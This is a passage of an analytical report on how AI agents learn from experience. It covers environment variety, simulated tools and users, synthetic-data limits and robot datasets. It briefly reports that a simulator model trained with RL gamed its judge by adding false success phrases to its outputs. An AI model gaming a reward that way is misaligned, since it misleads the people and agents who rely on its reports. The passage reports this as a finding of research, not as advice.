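These experiments use the word "environment" for very different things. In the mathematics runs, all 256 environments are versions of one Python tool. Some allow a particular library and others block it, and some cut off the output after 200 characters. The 0.41 therefore measures the value of varying a single tool, and is weak evidence of the value of experience in different kinds of environments.

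He et al. distinguish three kinds of variation. A new world is a different code repository, app or website, with its own state. New structure keeps the same world but changes how the model acts, what it sees or how a program checks the result, for example by using a test program that reports errors in another format. New content changes only the details, for example by using a different random seed to generate them.

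To compare worlds with structure, they kept the number of environments at 64 and changed how they divided it. One run used 64 versions of a single repository, and another used 8 versions of each of 8 repositories. The amount of computing and the number of rollouts stayed the same. The success rates were:

| Worlds × versions of each | Software | Apps | Websites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 64 | 18.0% | 28.1% | 24.0% |
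| 2 × 32 | 22.4% | 32.8% | 28.5% |
| 4 × 16 | 25.2% | 35.6% | 31.3% |
| 8 × 8 | 26.1% | 36.5% | – |

The gains are clear without any formula, and they are the paper's best evidence that variety matters. The software test used different repositories from those in training, and the app test required at least one app the model had never used. The website test was easier in this respect because its tasks came from the same five sites as the training tasks.

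The fitted exponents are 0.44 for worlds, 0.28 for structure and 0.07 for content, so doubling the variety of each would cut the reducible loss by about 26%, 18% and 5% respectively. Varying structure therefore helps about as much as adding new tasks, and varying content helps less than adding rollouts. But the estimate for worlds is based on at most 8 worlds, or 11 repositories in one additional experiment. In the software column, successive doublings added 4.4, 2.8 and 0.9 points, so the ninety-thousandth repository may add far less than the ninth.

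Variety also costs money. The researchers spent $4.10 to generate each new structural version and $0.18 to generate each new task, and the two had similar exponents, so new tasks were better value. They estimate that new worlds are the best value of all up to about $40 each, but acknowledge that a repository with working tests probably costs more than that. Developers pay about $20,000 for copied websites, which is 500 times that limit, although one site can support hundreds of tasks and a large developer's budget would change the calculation. A developer can therefore reasonably repeat tasks many times even if it knows that a new environment would teach more.

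### Tests on unfamiliar environments

These exponents come from training and testing within one kind of work. A model that practised on repositories was tested on other repositories, which is very different from using what it learned to predict the effects of actions elsewhere. Two other studies from 2026 test models on benchmarks built separately from the training environments, though all of them involve calling software tools.

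In *EnvFactory*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to find descriptions of real online tools, write working imitations with their own databases, and test them. This produced 85 environments with 842 tools, in areas such as travel, finance and office work. The researchers then made the users' requests less explicit, since real people leave out details that an assistant can work out. Training improved Qwen3 models by up to 15% on a function-calling benchmark, 8.6% on one with real tool servers and 6% on conversational ones.

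Xu and colleagues report better results than earlier projects that often had five times as many environments. If that is right, the number of environments is also a crude measure, because a few well-made ones with realistic requests can work better than many poor ones. However, the figures are the best gains across several models, and only 953 of the 2,575 training examples were for RL. The other 1,622 were for supervised fine-tuning, so the gains can't all come from the model learning from its own actions.

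In *EnvSched*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026) kept a fixed set of 2,550 tasks in 51 environments and changed how often the model practised on each. Half of each training batch went to the environments and tasks the model had seen least. The other half went to tasks on which the scheduler predicted that the model's eight rollouts would differ most in score, because GRPO learns from those differences. After 40 weight updates (20,480 rollouts), Qwen3-8B had a higher average score on three outside benchmarks than it reached with random selection at any point in 120 updates (61,440 rollouts).

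The choice of tasks improved along with the variety, so this doesn't isolate the effect of variety. Yang and colleagues report that neither half of the method was enough by itself. The benefit of such training can also be uneven. On a function-calling benchmark, Qwen3-8B scored 28.9 before training, 33.9 after 200 updates with random selection and 37.9 with the scheduler. On ACEBench-Agent, another tool-use test, its score fell from 58.7 to 55.3 with random selection and stayed at 58.7 with the scheduler.

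### Does training on code help with anything else?

Large models provide a harder test of transfer, because their developers measure skills far from the training tasks. Xiaomi reports that RL on software tasks also made its model better at other agentic tasks, mathematics, programming problems and general reasoning, and concludes that agentic training develops "broadly transferable problem-solving capabilities". This challenges Ord's view that RL teaches narrow skills. By contrast, training on agentic tasks neither helped nor harmed the single-response STEM work of Microsoft AI's model.

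Xiaomi's result comes from RL on software tasks, so an improvement in mathematics had to come from practice at something else, while Microsoft AI mixed agentic tasks with STEM problems in the same run. If software work teaches a model to plan and to check its results, direct practice on mathematics may teach the same habits faster, and adding agentic tasks would then bring no further improvement.

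Both results could also reflect practice in reasoning, the explanation suggested earlier for why STEM problems helped Microsoft AI's agent. RL on software tasks also trains the thinking that the agent writes before it acts, so Xiaomi's gain in mathematics may not be evidence that the model learned more about the effects of actions. The gains on other agentic tasks are more relevant, but better reasoning could explain those too.

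Xiaomi justifies training separate specialists and then combining them by pointing to a "see-saw" effect in ordinary post-training, where improving one skill makes others worse. If software training reliably improved all other skills, there would be less need for specialists. The see-saw effect and broad transfer can both be real, since early gains across all skills may give way to trade-offs as a model becomes more specialised. But Xiaomi's evidence for broad transfer lacks a comparison with a model that received the same amount of RL on single-answer problems. Microsoft AI gives no figures with its finding, so it is hard to tell whether "neither positively nor negatively" means no effect or one too small to notice.

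To settle this, researchers could train two copies of one model with the same amount of RL compute, one on software tasks and the other on single-answer problems. If the software copy then did better with unfamiliar tools, the advantage would have to come from acting and seeing results, or from other features of software work, rather than from general reasoning practice.

### Is variety a precondition?

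In *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, Zhang and colleagues argue that an agent can't become general without training in environments whose rules differ, a stronger claim than any of these experiments can support. In their view, more rollouts make an agent better at its existing tasks and more tasks widen what it can do under the same rules, but neither prepares it for a change in the available actions, their effects, or how the results come back. An agent that meets many sets of rules can't rely on one fixed strategy, so it has to learn how to work out new rules by trying things. They say people do this constantly because we keep entering places that work differently.

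They also propose a way to check that two environments really differ. Suppose an agent follows a strategy π for H steps in environments E and E′. The distance between the environments is

d(E, E′) = sup over π of D( P(z₁ … z_H | π, E), P(z₁ … z_H | π, E′) )

where each z is one record of an observation, an action and any signal returned, such as a test result. D measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and "sup" picks out the strategy that separates them best. If the distance is zero, no strategy in the set can tell the environments apart, and the second one adds nothing however different its code is.

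The distance between two environments can be above zero even if the second teaches nothing new. For example, a hotel booking tool and a dentist's booking tool return different words, so the distance between them is positive even if their actions have the same kind of effect. The exponent of 0.07 for new content suggests that such differences add very little. A more useful measure would compare what the actions change and ignore the vocabulary. He and colleagues try to do roughly this when they classify environments by their tools, their state and the effects of each call.

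The word "precondition" may also be too strong, because a language model starts RL after reading about an enormous range of places and activities and so may need less variety in its own experience than an agent that starts with nothing. If Xiaomi's transfer result holds up, a model can improve at other agentic tasks after RL on software alone. Zhang and colleagues would reply that those tasks still have familiar kinds of rules. The experiments so far can't settle the disagreement, because even the outside benchmarks use software tools that return text.

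### What an extra action is worth

Going from 16 to 128 rollouts per task raised the earlier estimate for Xiaomi's software agent from 77 million actions to 614 million. For software, He et al. fitted exponents of 0.39 for environments, 0.24 for tasks and 0.10 for rollouts on the 8-billion-weight model. At face value, eight times as many rollouts would cut the reducible loss by 19%, since 8^(−0.10) is 0.81. About 2.4 times as many tasks would give the same reduction with 183 million actions, and 1.7 times as many environments would give it with 131 million.

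These conversions extrapolate the exponents well beyond the data behind them, and the trial runs suggest that variety's real advantage is smaller. Still, two runs could plausibly teach a model the same amount even if one takes almost five times as many actions as the other. So an estimate of actions that leaves out the number of tasks and environments can't show which of two models had more useful experience.

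The swap experiment gives good reason to think that training on problems from Microsoft AI's 94,044 repositories produces a better programmer than training on the same number of problems from one repository would, including on programs the model has never seen. For learning the effects of actions in general, the relevant number is how many kinds of effect the model has encountered, and a run could reach ten billion terminal actions without adding a new kind.

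## Can language models simulate users and environments?

Language models can simulate tools and people well enough to teach an agent useful habits, such as opening a web page instead of relying on its summary. But a simulated reply is a model's prediction of what would happen, so practicing with it can't correct a mistake that the simulating model also makes. Developers use simulations because real services cost money, fail unpredictably and hold private data. Simulations include programs that a model wrote in advance, replies that a model writes during the rollout, and models that play the user. They differ in how much they teach the agent about the real world.

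### What happens in one step

Suppose a model practising customer service calls a tool to cancel an order. Another model may have written the program that contains this tool. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, used GPT-5 to write 1,000 environments of this kind, with a method called Agent World Model. On average, each has 35 Python tools and a database with 18.5 tables and 129 records. The cancellation tool finds the order's row, applies any rules in its code, changes the status and returns a message. The database stores the change, so the order is still cancelled if the model looks it up later.

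GPT-5 writes these programs before training starts. It expanded the names of 100 popular websites into 1,000 scenarios, wrote ten tasks for each scenario, and then designed the database and tools the tasks needed. When a piece of code crashed, GPT-5 received the error message and had up to five attempts to fix the code. The process cost about $57 per hundred environments, far less than programmers charge to copy a single website.

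In a simulated environment, a language model writes the reply when an agent calls a tool. ToolEnv, built by Yue and colleagues, simulates 50,011 real tools. Rules first check that the tool exists and that the call includes the required details, and sometimes return a deliberate fault such as a network failure. If ToolEnv has a stored answer to the request, it reuses it. Otherwise a model with 14 billion weights, fine-tuned on examples of requests and responses, writes a new one. Asked to cancel order 4417, this model would probably report success, because cancellations usually succeed, but it has no database to ensure that a later lookup agrees.

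A simulated user is a language model that plays the person the agent is serving. In Xu and colleagues' setup, the user receives the agent's message and can add information, answer a question or do something the agent asked for. The conversation ends when the user sends a stop signal or when the conversation reaches a limit. Xu and colleagues also separate details a customer would know, such as a name or a city, from those only the system would know, such as a hotel's internal number, which the agent has to get from another tool.

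Developers often combine simulated users with tools that run as programs. In *ToolVerse*, Zhou, Yue and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 422 collections of tools as programs with small databases and had the DeepSeek-V3.2 model play the user during RL.

### The circularity argument

The main objection to simulation is that it is circular. A simulator computes each reply from the text it is given and from weights trained on records, so the reply is a prediction based on those records. The learner's action has no effect outside the simulator, so no real outcome can contradict the prediction. RL then strengthens whichever actions did well according to the predictions. However many trials the learner runs, it tests its actions only against another model's predictions about the world.

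Information theory gives this a precise form. Let W be the facts about the world, M everything that the learner and the simulator contain before practice begins, including any text supplied to them, and Z the rollouts they produce together. Z depends on W only through M, so

I(W; Z) ≤ I(W; M)

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The rollouts can't contain more information about the world than the two models already had between them. With a real environment the inequality no longer holds, because each observation depends on W directly.

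In the example of boxes that contain a prize or a frog, a simulator trained on the expert's records has seen only boxes with prizes. A learner that practises with it finds a prize in every box, although about half of real boxes contain frogs, so more practice makes the learner more confident in the false belief that every box contains a prize.

A simulator can combine things it learned in training to predict a reply it never saw, so the common claim that it can only return what its training contained is slightly too strong. *Qwen-AgentWorld*, whose models learn to predict what environments return, describes a case in which the model had to predict the output of a command that requests data from a local server and formats it. The model worked out that Node.js was missing, so the server had never started, the request would silently return nothing, and the formatting program would fail with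 a particular error. The training data need not have contained that exact session, but the model learned each step of this reasoning from records. If one step is wrong, the learner gets a wrong reply that looks just like a right one.

The argument applies only partly to model-written programs. Python and the database software determine what the code does, so it can behave in ways that the model that wrote it did not predict. When Wang and colleagues had two other models inspect 100 of the environments, one reported bugs in 74% of them and the other in 83%. In a manual inspection, 14% of the bugs came from operations that broke the database's own constraints. A learner in such an environment therefore observes the real effects of its actions on software. But GPT-5's code determines whether a simulated shop takes back a worn jacket, so the learner isn't observing how a real shop would respond.

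### Real traces and stored answers

One reply to the objection is that simulators can learn from records of real tools. The inequality limits the information in the rollouts to what the learner and the simulator have together, so the learner can still gain any information that only the simulator has. The simulator then passes on what is in the records, so their number and coverage matter.

Yue and colleagues started with 747,226 pairs of requests and responses and kept 241,949 after cleaning. The largest source, with 105,877 pairs, consists of calls to tools on RapidAPI, a marketplace for online services. Together, the sources cover at most 11,955 tools, less than a quarter of the 50,011 that ToolEnv simulates. For the rest, the model has to predict responses from the tool's description and from similar tools. Another 10,000 pairs come from a project on simulating environments with reasoning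 models, and language models helped clean and complete the data, so the pairs aren't purely records of real tools.

Another reply is to store real answers and return them unchanged. A stored answer is as faithful as the tool that gave it, but it only covers requests that somebody has already made. It can also go out of date within a rollout. If the learner cancels order 4417, returning an answer to "show order 4417" that was stored before the cancellation would hide the effect of the learner's action. ToolEnv also adds its simulated answers to the store to save compute, so an invented answer can come back many times and look like a stable fact.

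*Qwen-AgentWorld*, which Alibaba's Qwen team published in June 2026, is a much larger attempt to train simulators on real records. Its two models, with 35 billion and 397 billion weights, predict the next observation from a rollout's history and latest action. They were trained on more than 10 million recorded rollouts from the team's own machines, public sources such as recordings of terminal sessions, and earlier work on Qwen's agents. At 13.4 steps each, the average in the data for one training stage, these rollouts would contain about 134 million actions and observations, compared with a central estimate of 77 million actions for Xiaomi's software agent. However, the simulators learned from records of actions that other agents chose.

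Training had three stages. The first was ordinary next-token prediction. For this stage, the team added texts on subjects such as law, medicine and finance, and masked most tokens in observations that just repeated the request. The second stage used 7,094 examples with written reasoning before the prediction. The third used RL to train the model to predict one step from each of 92,308 rollouts.

To measure fidelity, the team collected 2,170 steps that strong agents had taken in real environments, and compared each model's prediction with what the environment had actually returned. GPT-5.2 scored the predictions for format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and quality, on a scale that runs from 0 to 100 after conversion. The table gives the average score in each domain:

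| Domain | Qwen-AgentWorld, 397B | Best general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| Tool servers | 68.2 | 70.1 |
| Web search | 37.8 | 37.3 |
| Terminal | 57.7 | 59.2 |
| Software engineering | 68.5 | 66.3 |
| Android phone | about 60 | 61.7 |
| Websites | 51.0 | 54.7 |
| Desktop computer | 67.9 | 70.2 |

In the last three domains, the model predicts a text description of the screen, not an image. The larger Qwen model has the highest average score, 58.7 against 58.3 for GPT-5.4, but it leads in only two of the seven domains. Different general-purpose models lead in the other five. The gain from the special training is clearer in comparison with the same model before that training, which scored 54.7.

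Factual accuracy was the weakest of the five qualities for every judge the team tried, and search was the weakest domain because it depends on facts about a changing web. The circularity argument predicts these weaknesses, since a model can learn how a search engine lays out its results but doesn't have today's results in its weights.

The fidelity scores may even overstate the simulators' accuracy on this point. The judge requires an exact match only for content that follows from the rollout, such as the result of a calculation or a file that the agent wrote. For facts set before the rollout began, such as the version of an installed program, it accepts a plausible answer, which is fair, since no simulator could guess the version. But an agent can learn those facts only from the real system, and a simulator can get all of them wrong and still score well.

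RL also introduced a new kind of error, in which the simulator added phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" to its predicted observations because they raised the judge's score. An agent trained against such a simulator could learn that its actions work when they don't. The team reduced the problem by basing a tenth of the score on exact checks by a program and by having the judge mark more of the content as either right or wrong.

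### Practice without new facts

Simulation can also help if practice gets a model to apply knowledge it already has. The inequality limits how much information the rollouts contain, but a model may fail at a task even when it has all the information it needs.

The best evidence comes from search training in fictional settings. The Qwen team built 1,000 of these settings, each based on a database of 300 to 500 rows of invented facts, such as a 2029 ranking of fictional smartphones. The simulator replaced the search engine and wrote the results. The team then tested the agents on WideSearch, a benchmark of 200 tasks that involve collecting facts from the real web into tables. A model with 35 billion weights improved from 34.0 to 50.3, and one with 397 billion improved from 70.1 to 74.0.

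Almost none of that gain can come from learning facts about the world, because the facts in training were false. The agents learned to rephrase queries, compare sources and keep searching when the first results were incomplete. Because the facts were false, they also couldn't answer from memory. So practice in simulation can improve an agent's behaviour without teaching it anything new about the world. This is a reply to the circularity argument that accepts its main claim.

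The team also trained an agent's own model to predict observations, a method related to that of Shrivastava and colleagues. During this training, the model predicted one observation at a time and made no tool calls. Without further training, its success rate rose from 33.3% to 39.6% on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0 and from 64.5% to 67.9% on SWE-bench Verified. Its average score on a function-calling benchmark rose from 62.3 to 71.3, although the prediction training included no tasks of that kind.

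One of the rollouts involved setting up a mail server that kept rejecting an address. Before this training, the model predicted that changing the delivery route would solve the problem, and it ran out of time trying variations. Afterwards it predicted that the server would reject the address before checking the route, so it added the address to the list of accepted recipients, and the tests passed. This single case doesn't show whether the model learned the rule from the new records or had read the server's manual in pretraining and only now used it.

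In a more informative experiment, the team used only terminal data for the prediction training and tested the model on three other domains as well. Predictions improved by 14.2 points for terminals, 11.5 for software engineering, 11.8 for search and 5.0 for tool servers. The researchers conclude that the model learned general knowledge of how environments respond to actions. But the gains in the other domains appeared within the first 10 updates, and terminal records contain little information about search engines. It seems more likely that the model quickly learned how to approach the prediction task and then applied knowledge it already had. That would still be useful, since an agent that stops to predict the result of a command may avoid some mistakes.

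### Training in simulation and outside it

Wang and colleagues compared their programs with direct simulation. They trained Qwen3 models on the same tasks and tools in two ways, once with the programs running and once with GPT-5 writing the replies. They then tested the models on function calling and on τ²-bench, a set of customer-service conversations. They also tried a grader that read only the transcript of a rollout, whereas their standard grader also compares the database before and after. The results, in per cent:

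| Test and model | Before RL | GPT-5 writes the replies | Programs, transcript-only grader | Programs, standard grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling, 4B | 54.9 | 55.5 | 51.9 | 64.5 |
| Function calling, 8B | 53.8 | 52.5 | 55.5 | 65.9 |
| Function calling, 14B | 61.3 | 67.7 | 65.4 | 70.2 |
| τ²-bench, 4B | 15.8 | 13.7 | 15.7 | 22.6 |
| τ²-bench, 8B | 26.4 | 31.3 | 26.4 | 33.5 |
| τ²-bench, 14B | 36.7 | 31.4 | 31.0 | 39.0 |

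With the standard grader, the programs beat simulation in all six rows, and also at all three model sizes on a third benchmark. Wang and colleagues attribute this to consistent state, which gives a more stable signal than replies a model makes up. But with the transcript-only grader, the programs beat simulation in only two of the six rows, so much of the advantage seems to come from how the runs are scored. A database shows whether an order was really cancelled, while a grader that reads only the transcript has to rely on the agent's account and the tool's reply.

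The programs also taught the models that one of the available tools always fits, which isn't true outside the training environments. Every task could be solved with the tools, and the scoring penalised a model for declining to call one. On tests of whether a model recognises that no available tool fits, the 8-billion-weight model's score fell from 76.4 to 70.8.

The Qwen team trained two agents from the same 35-billion-weight model, one with simulated search over fictional worlds and the other with a live search engine. During the first 60 updates, the simulated-search agent reached 50.3 on WideSearch and the live-search agent reached 45.6. The team had instructed the simulator to withhold full answers from its search summaries so that the agent had to open pages. The simulated-search agent went from opening 2.5 pages per attempt to 4.0, while the live-search agent fell to 1.5 because real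 summaries often contained enough information.

The benefit came from controlling the exercise, which was harder and closer to what the benchmark rewards, so this doesn't show that simulated replies are better than real ones. A developer could make a real search engine harder in the same way by shortening its summaries. The agent also learned from the fictional worlds that summaries are usually incomplete, which is less true of the real web.

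Training with simulated tool servers helped little unless the simulator received a description of the state behind each task, such as the contents of a database, and instructions about which errors to return. Without this information, scores on one benchmark of multi-step tasks fell from 32.4 to 31.5 and on another rose from 21.5 to 24.6. With it, they reached 36.1 and 33.8. The descriptions came from successful rollouts in real environments, so part of the improvement came from giving the simulator more facts about the world. The quality of the simulator also matters. In 4,000 simulated settings based on a general-purpose computer assistant, training with the larger Qwen-AgentWorld model as the simulator raised two benchmark scores by 4.3 and 7.1 points. With a general-purpose Qwen model as the simulator, one score rose by 1.3 points and the other fell by 0.1.

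### Simulated and real customers

There is much less evidence on simulated users. On the conversation benchmark τ²-bench, a language model also plays the customer, so a higher score shows only that an agent has become better at serving simulated customers. The improvement may not even come from better conversation, since Wang and colleagues' environments contain no dialogue and their 8-billion-weight model still rose from 26.4% to 33.5%.

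Simulated customers may also ask for things differently from real ones. Xu and colleagues note that synthetic requests often read like a list of instructions, because their creators want the tasks to be solvable. A person might ask to cancel "the jacket", while a synthetic customer gives the order number, the reason and the preferred refund. Xu and colleagues therefore have a model rewrite the requests to skip obvious steps, add some ambiguity and sometimes include a related second goal. This makes the training harder and more realistic, but the phrasing still comes from a model rather than from real customers.

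The way rollouts are scored can make the simulated user's behaviour matter less. Zhou and colleagues give full marks for a turn if the agent's tool calls include the expected ones with the right details. An agent that made the right calls but angered the customer would score as well as a polite agent that made the same calls, so the simulated user's reaction affects the weight updates only if it changes which calls the agent makes.

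Researchers could test simulated users with the method used for tools, by stopping recorded conversations between people and agents partway through and comparing the simulated reply with what the person actually wrote. This would be harder to score than a terminal command, because the same person might answer a question in several reasonable ways. Researchers would have to compare many replies at once, for instance by the share of customers who give up after a refusal. Even that would be a weak test of the effects of actions, because the recorded agent chose what to say, and a simulator can match those conversations and still be wrong about how people would react to something no agent had tried.

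### How much synthetic data is too much?

He and colleagues measured how far developers can mix synthetic data with real data before results get worse. Using the same model and kind of task as in their main experiment, they gradually increased the ratio of synthetic to real data and compared success with training on real data alone. They say that performance collapses at the ratio where success, having passed its peak, falls 5% below that baseline:

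| Kind of data | Synthetic-to-real ratio at collapse | Synthetic share at that ratio | Value of a synthetic item in a 1:1 mix (real = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environments | 9.4 | 90% | 0.71 |
| Tasks | 3.4 | 77% | 0.54 |
| Rollouts | 1.4 | 58% | 0.34 |

"Collapse" is a strong word for this, since if real data alone gave a success rate of 31.2%, the threshold would be 29.6%, only 1.6 points lower. Environments come first and rollouts last, the same order as for their exponents.

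He and colleagues attribute this to how much each kind of data is checked by something outside the model. A synthetic environment is code, so an interpreter checks it at every step and a tool that can't run fails at once. A synthetic task is checked only by whether a program can verify the answer. Nothing outside the model checks synthetic rollouts, so they repeat and amplify its mistakes. He and colleagues also measured how far the synthetic data drifted from real data as the ratio grew. Rollouts drifted fastest and environments slowest, including with a model from another family. This fits the circularity argument, since the data that depend most on a model's own predictions do harm soonest.

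The ratios are rough. Each comes from one method of generating data, and other methods gave 8.1 for environments, 2.8 for tasks and 1.2 to 1.7 for rollouts. Moving the threshold to the baseline should lower every ratio, because a falling curve reaches the baseline before it drops 5% below it, but the ratio for tasks rises from 3.4 to 4.0. The curves also climb above the baseline before they fall, and the curve for environments peaks at a ratio of 2.4. If the total amount of data stays fixed, a rise above the baseline conflicts with the paper's assumption that a synthetic item is worth at most one real item.

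The ratio of 9.4 also applies only to environments that are programs. The method behind it, Wang and colleagues' Agent World Model, uses code to determine what follows an action. In ToolEnv, or with a simulated customer, a model writes each observation and no interpreter checks it. By He and colleagues' explanation, such environments should tolerate a smaller synthetic share, so a developer can't use 9.4 to decide how many simulated customers to add for each real one.

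## How does robot experience compare in scale?

Robots act on physical objects, so no programmer or language model has to make up the results of their actions. Developers now train robots on as much as half a million hours of recordings, but people chose almost all of the recorded actions. Datasets in which robots chose their own actions are either much smaller or limited to one kind of work.

### Half a million hours

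The usual way to collect robot data is teleoperation, in which a person steers a robot by remote control while a computer records the camera images and the position of every motor. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (2025), Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, put the largest such dataset at about 8,800 hours, or one year of continuous data.

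Older public datasets were smaller. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), Xiaomi's report on a robot model, describes a collection of about 10,000 hours that includes the older datasets Bridge V2, RT-1 and DROID. More than 7,200 hours came from Xiaomi's own robots and more than 1,000 from hand-held devices, so the three public datasets together account for at most about 1,800 hours after Xiaomi removed idle stretches.

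Companies have since reported much larger datasets. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes how the robotics company Physical Intelligence pretrained a model on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many kinds of robot. In the same month, Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reported 270,000 hours, with another 10,000 being added every week. Five months later, Generalist's *GEN-1* reported half a million hours, about what that weekly rate would give.

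| Dataset | Date | Hours | Years of continuous data | How people supplied the actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest teleoperated dataset, by Goldberg's estimate | August 2025 | about 8,800 | 1 | Remote control of robots |
| π∗0.6 | November 2025 | tens of thousands | 1 to 10 | Demonstrations on many kinds of robot |
| GEN-0 | November 2025 | 270,000 | 31 | Wearable devices |
| GEN-1 | April 2026 | over 500,000 | 57 | Wearable devices |
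| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | July 2026 | over 100,000 | 11 | Hand-held grippers |

The three largest datasets grew quickly because collecting the data takes only a person with a device, not a robot, so a company can do it in thousands of places at once.

### A gripper without a robot

Xiaomi gave people hand-held Universal Manipulation Interface (UMI) grippers and cameras that film from the wearer's point of view. These people used the grippers for tasks in more than 1,700 scenarios across homes, shops, factories, offices and outdoor spaces, according to the announcement of *Xiaomi-Robotics-1*.

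Labelling 100,000 hours of recordings by hand would be impractical, so a program cuts each recording into pieces of equal length, and a vision-language model describes what changed in each piece, such as the gripper closing a drawer. Labelling the whole collection took about two weeks. In training, the robot model receives the scene at the start of a piece and the description of the change, and learns to produce the movements the person made.

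By the four tests from the first section, these recordings are real consequences of somebody else's actions:

- The learner didn't choose the action, because a person made every movement.
- Something outside the learner did determine the result, since the drawer was a real drawer.
- The cameras capture a good deal of that result. But the person may have felt the drawer stick and pulled harder, and the images may not show why. The model then faces the same problem as in the box example, where the records left out what the expert knew.
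- The data change the weights, but only by making the model imitate the person more closely.

The labels make the recordings somewhat better than plain imitation data because they connect a movement with its result, such as a drawer closing. But the model learns these connections only for movements that a competent person would make, and people closing drawers seldom test what happens when they push at the hinge.

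Even so, robots learn a lot from these records. Xiaomi took about 20,000 hours of the gripper data, pretrained copies of a model with 5 billion weights on different fractions of it, and gave every copy the same further training on the mixed collection of mostly robot data. It then tested the copies on real robots in rooms they had never seen, with tasks such as putting away shoes. A copy with no gripper data succeeded in 26% of attempts. Success rose to 53% with 2,500 hours and 75% with all 20,000. Doubling the data from 10,000 to 20,000 hours added 6 points. Xiaomi used a fifth of the data because of its computing budget, so the comparison doesn't show what the other 80,000 hours add.

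### From hours to decisions

We can compare these hours with the actions of language-model agents by converting the hours to decisions. One hundred thousand hours is 360 million seconds. If a person makes one decision every five seconds, such as reaching for a cup or setting it down, the recordings contain 72 million decisions, close to the central estimate of 77 million actions for Xiaomi's software agent.

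Five seconds is a reasonable guess at how long a robot takes to change something recognisable. *π0.7*, by Ai, Amin and colleagues, describes a later robot model from Physical Intelligence that can work towards a picture of what the scene should look like next. The system generates a new picture when the robot moves on to another part of the task, or after four seconds at the latest.

A robot's motors need instructions much more often than that. Most of Physical Intelligence's robots receive 50 control signals a second, which would add up to 18 billion over 100,000 hours. Most of these signals just continue a movement already under way, so counting them would overstate the number of choices. The π0.7 model plans 50 signals at a time and carries out 15 or 25 of them before planning again. It therefore makes a new choice two or three times a second, which would give between 720 million and 1.2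 billion choices in 100,000 hours.

Each unit for robots has a rough counterpart for language models:

| Unit | 100,000 hours of gripper data | Software agent, central estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Whole attempts | 1.9 million, at 3.2 minutes each | 1.92 million rollouts |
| Decisions | 72 million, at one every five seconds | 77 million steps |
| Smallest outputs | 18 billion control signals | 48 billion tokens, if the model wrote half of the text |

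The two columns are similar in size within each row. The near match in the first two rows is a coincidence of the assumptions, since 3.2 minutes is the typical length of one phone-packing task and the rollout figures are guesses. Comparing across rows can give almost any answer. Robots have 230 times as many control signals as language models have typed commands, but language models have 670 times as many tokens as robots have five-second decisions. The same choice of unit arises in the next section, which covers counts of infants' movements.

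Even a fair unit of comparison leaves out some differences. A robot can learn something from repeating an action because no two grasps of a real shirt are quite alike, while a software agent in a deterministic container can't. On the other hand, the software agent chose its 77 million actions, whereas the robot chose none of the actions in the gripper data.

### When the robot chooses

Reinforcement learning on a physical robot passes all four tests. The robot picks a movement, real objects determine what follows, cameras record the result, and training changes the weights. The review *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) reports that QT-Opt, an early project, trained a grasping system on more than 580,000 real grasps. If each grasp counts as one decision, this total is less than 1% of the central estimate for the software agent.

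Amin and colleagues applied RL to a much more capable robot model. The robot attempts a task such as making an espresso, and a person marks the attempt as a success or a failure. A second network learns from all the attempts so far to predict how many steps remain before success. An action is labeled "positive" if it leaves the robot sufficiently closer to success than the network predicted, and "negative" otherwise. The robot model then trains on every attempt, successful or not, with these labels attached. When the model is deployed, it is given the label "positive", so it produces the kind of action that received that label in training.

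This gives each action its own credit, while the agentic training described earlier usually gives every step of a rollout the same score. A robot that spills the coffee in the middle of an otherwise good attempt can learn that the spill was the bad part. However, an expert can take over during an attempt to correct a mistake. These corrections are demonstrations within the robot's own experience, and training always labels them as positive.

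On the two hardest kinds of task, folding varied laundry and making espresso, successes per hour more than doubled and failures fell by at least half. The robot made espresso for 13 hours straight. One round of collecting attempts and retraining was often enough for a large improvement.

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) gives the clearest account of how much data such training involves. In it, 96 two-armed robots learned to pack a phone, charger, cable, case and manual into a box and close it. They made 9,834 attempts in one day, over 660 robot-hours, or just under seven hours per robot. They started from a model that had already learned from human demonstrations and corrections. During the run, people only marked each attempt as a success or failure, watched for safety and reset the scene.

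The method uses failures to decide which parts of successful attempts to train on more often. When an attempt fails, the program takes up to three seconds of recording from just before the end and searches the fleet's successful attempts for similar-looking moments. It typically selects the ten closest matches and adds a second on either side of each. Success on two robots not used in training rose from 79.2% to 98.3%, over 120 trials. Across five tasks, with fleets of 16 to 96 robots, average success rose from 81.0% to 97.3%.

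In a test with 16 robots, the full method raised performance from 79.2% to 86.7%, but training on the robots' successes without the search for similar moments lowered it to 64.2%. With only eight robots, training made the model worse at packing phones and assembling a stool, possibly because there were too few successful attempts to cover the different ways of failing.

The robots train only on actions from successful attempts. This teaches the model which movements to make and is a good way to become reliable at packing phones, but it doesn't teach what a wrong movement would cause. Software agents that learn only from their successes have the same limitation.

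On average, 65 of the robots were moving at any time, which gives about 450 hours of action, or 320,000 decisions at one every five seconds. The fleet would need about 240 such days to reach 77 million. Xiaomi's 10,000 software containers could run more attempts than this in a single round, and nobody has to reset physical objects between attempts. Physical faults interrupted part of the robot fleet every 22 minutes on average, but the system kept the other robots working and lost only 1.3% of the total time.

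Robots at work can supply far more experience. Machines from Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, have sorted over 100 million packages in warehouses and postal facilities. A talk announcement by Goldberg gives the total time as 200,000 hours, or one package every 7.2 seconds. If each package counts as one decision, these robots have made more decisions than the central estimate for the software agent. The robots chose the actions and dropped a package a few times an hour, so their experience includes failures. But it covers only one kind of action, and conventional engineering governs part of how the robots move.

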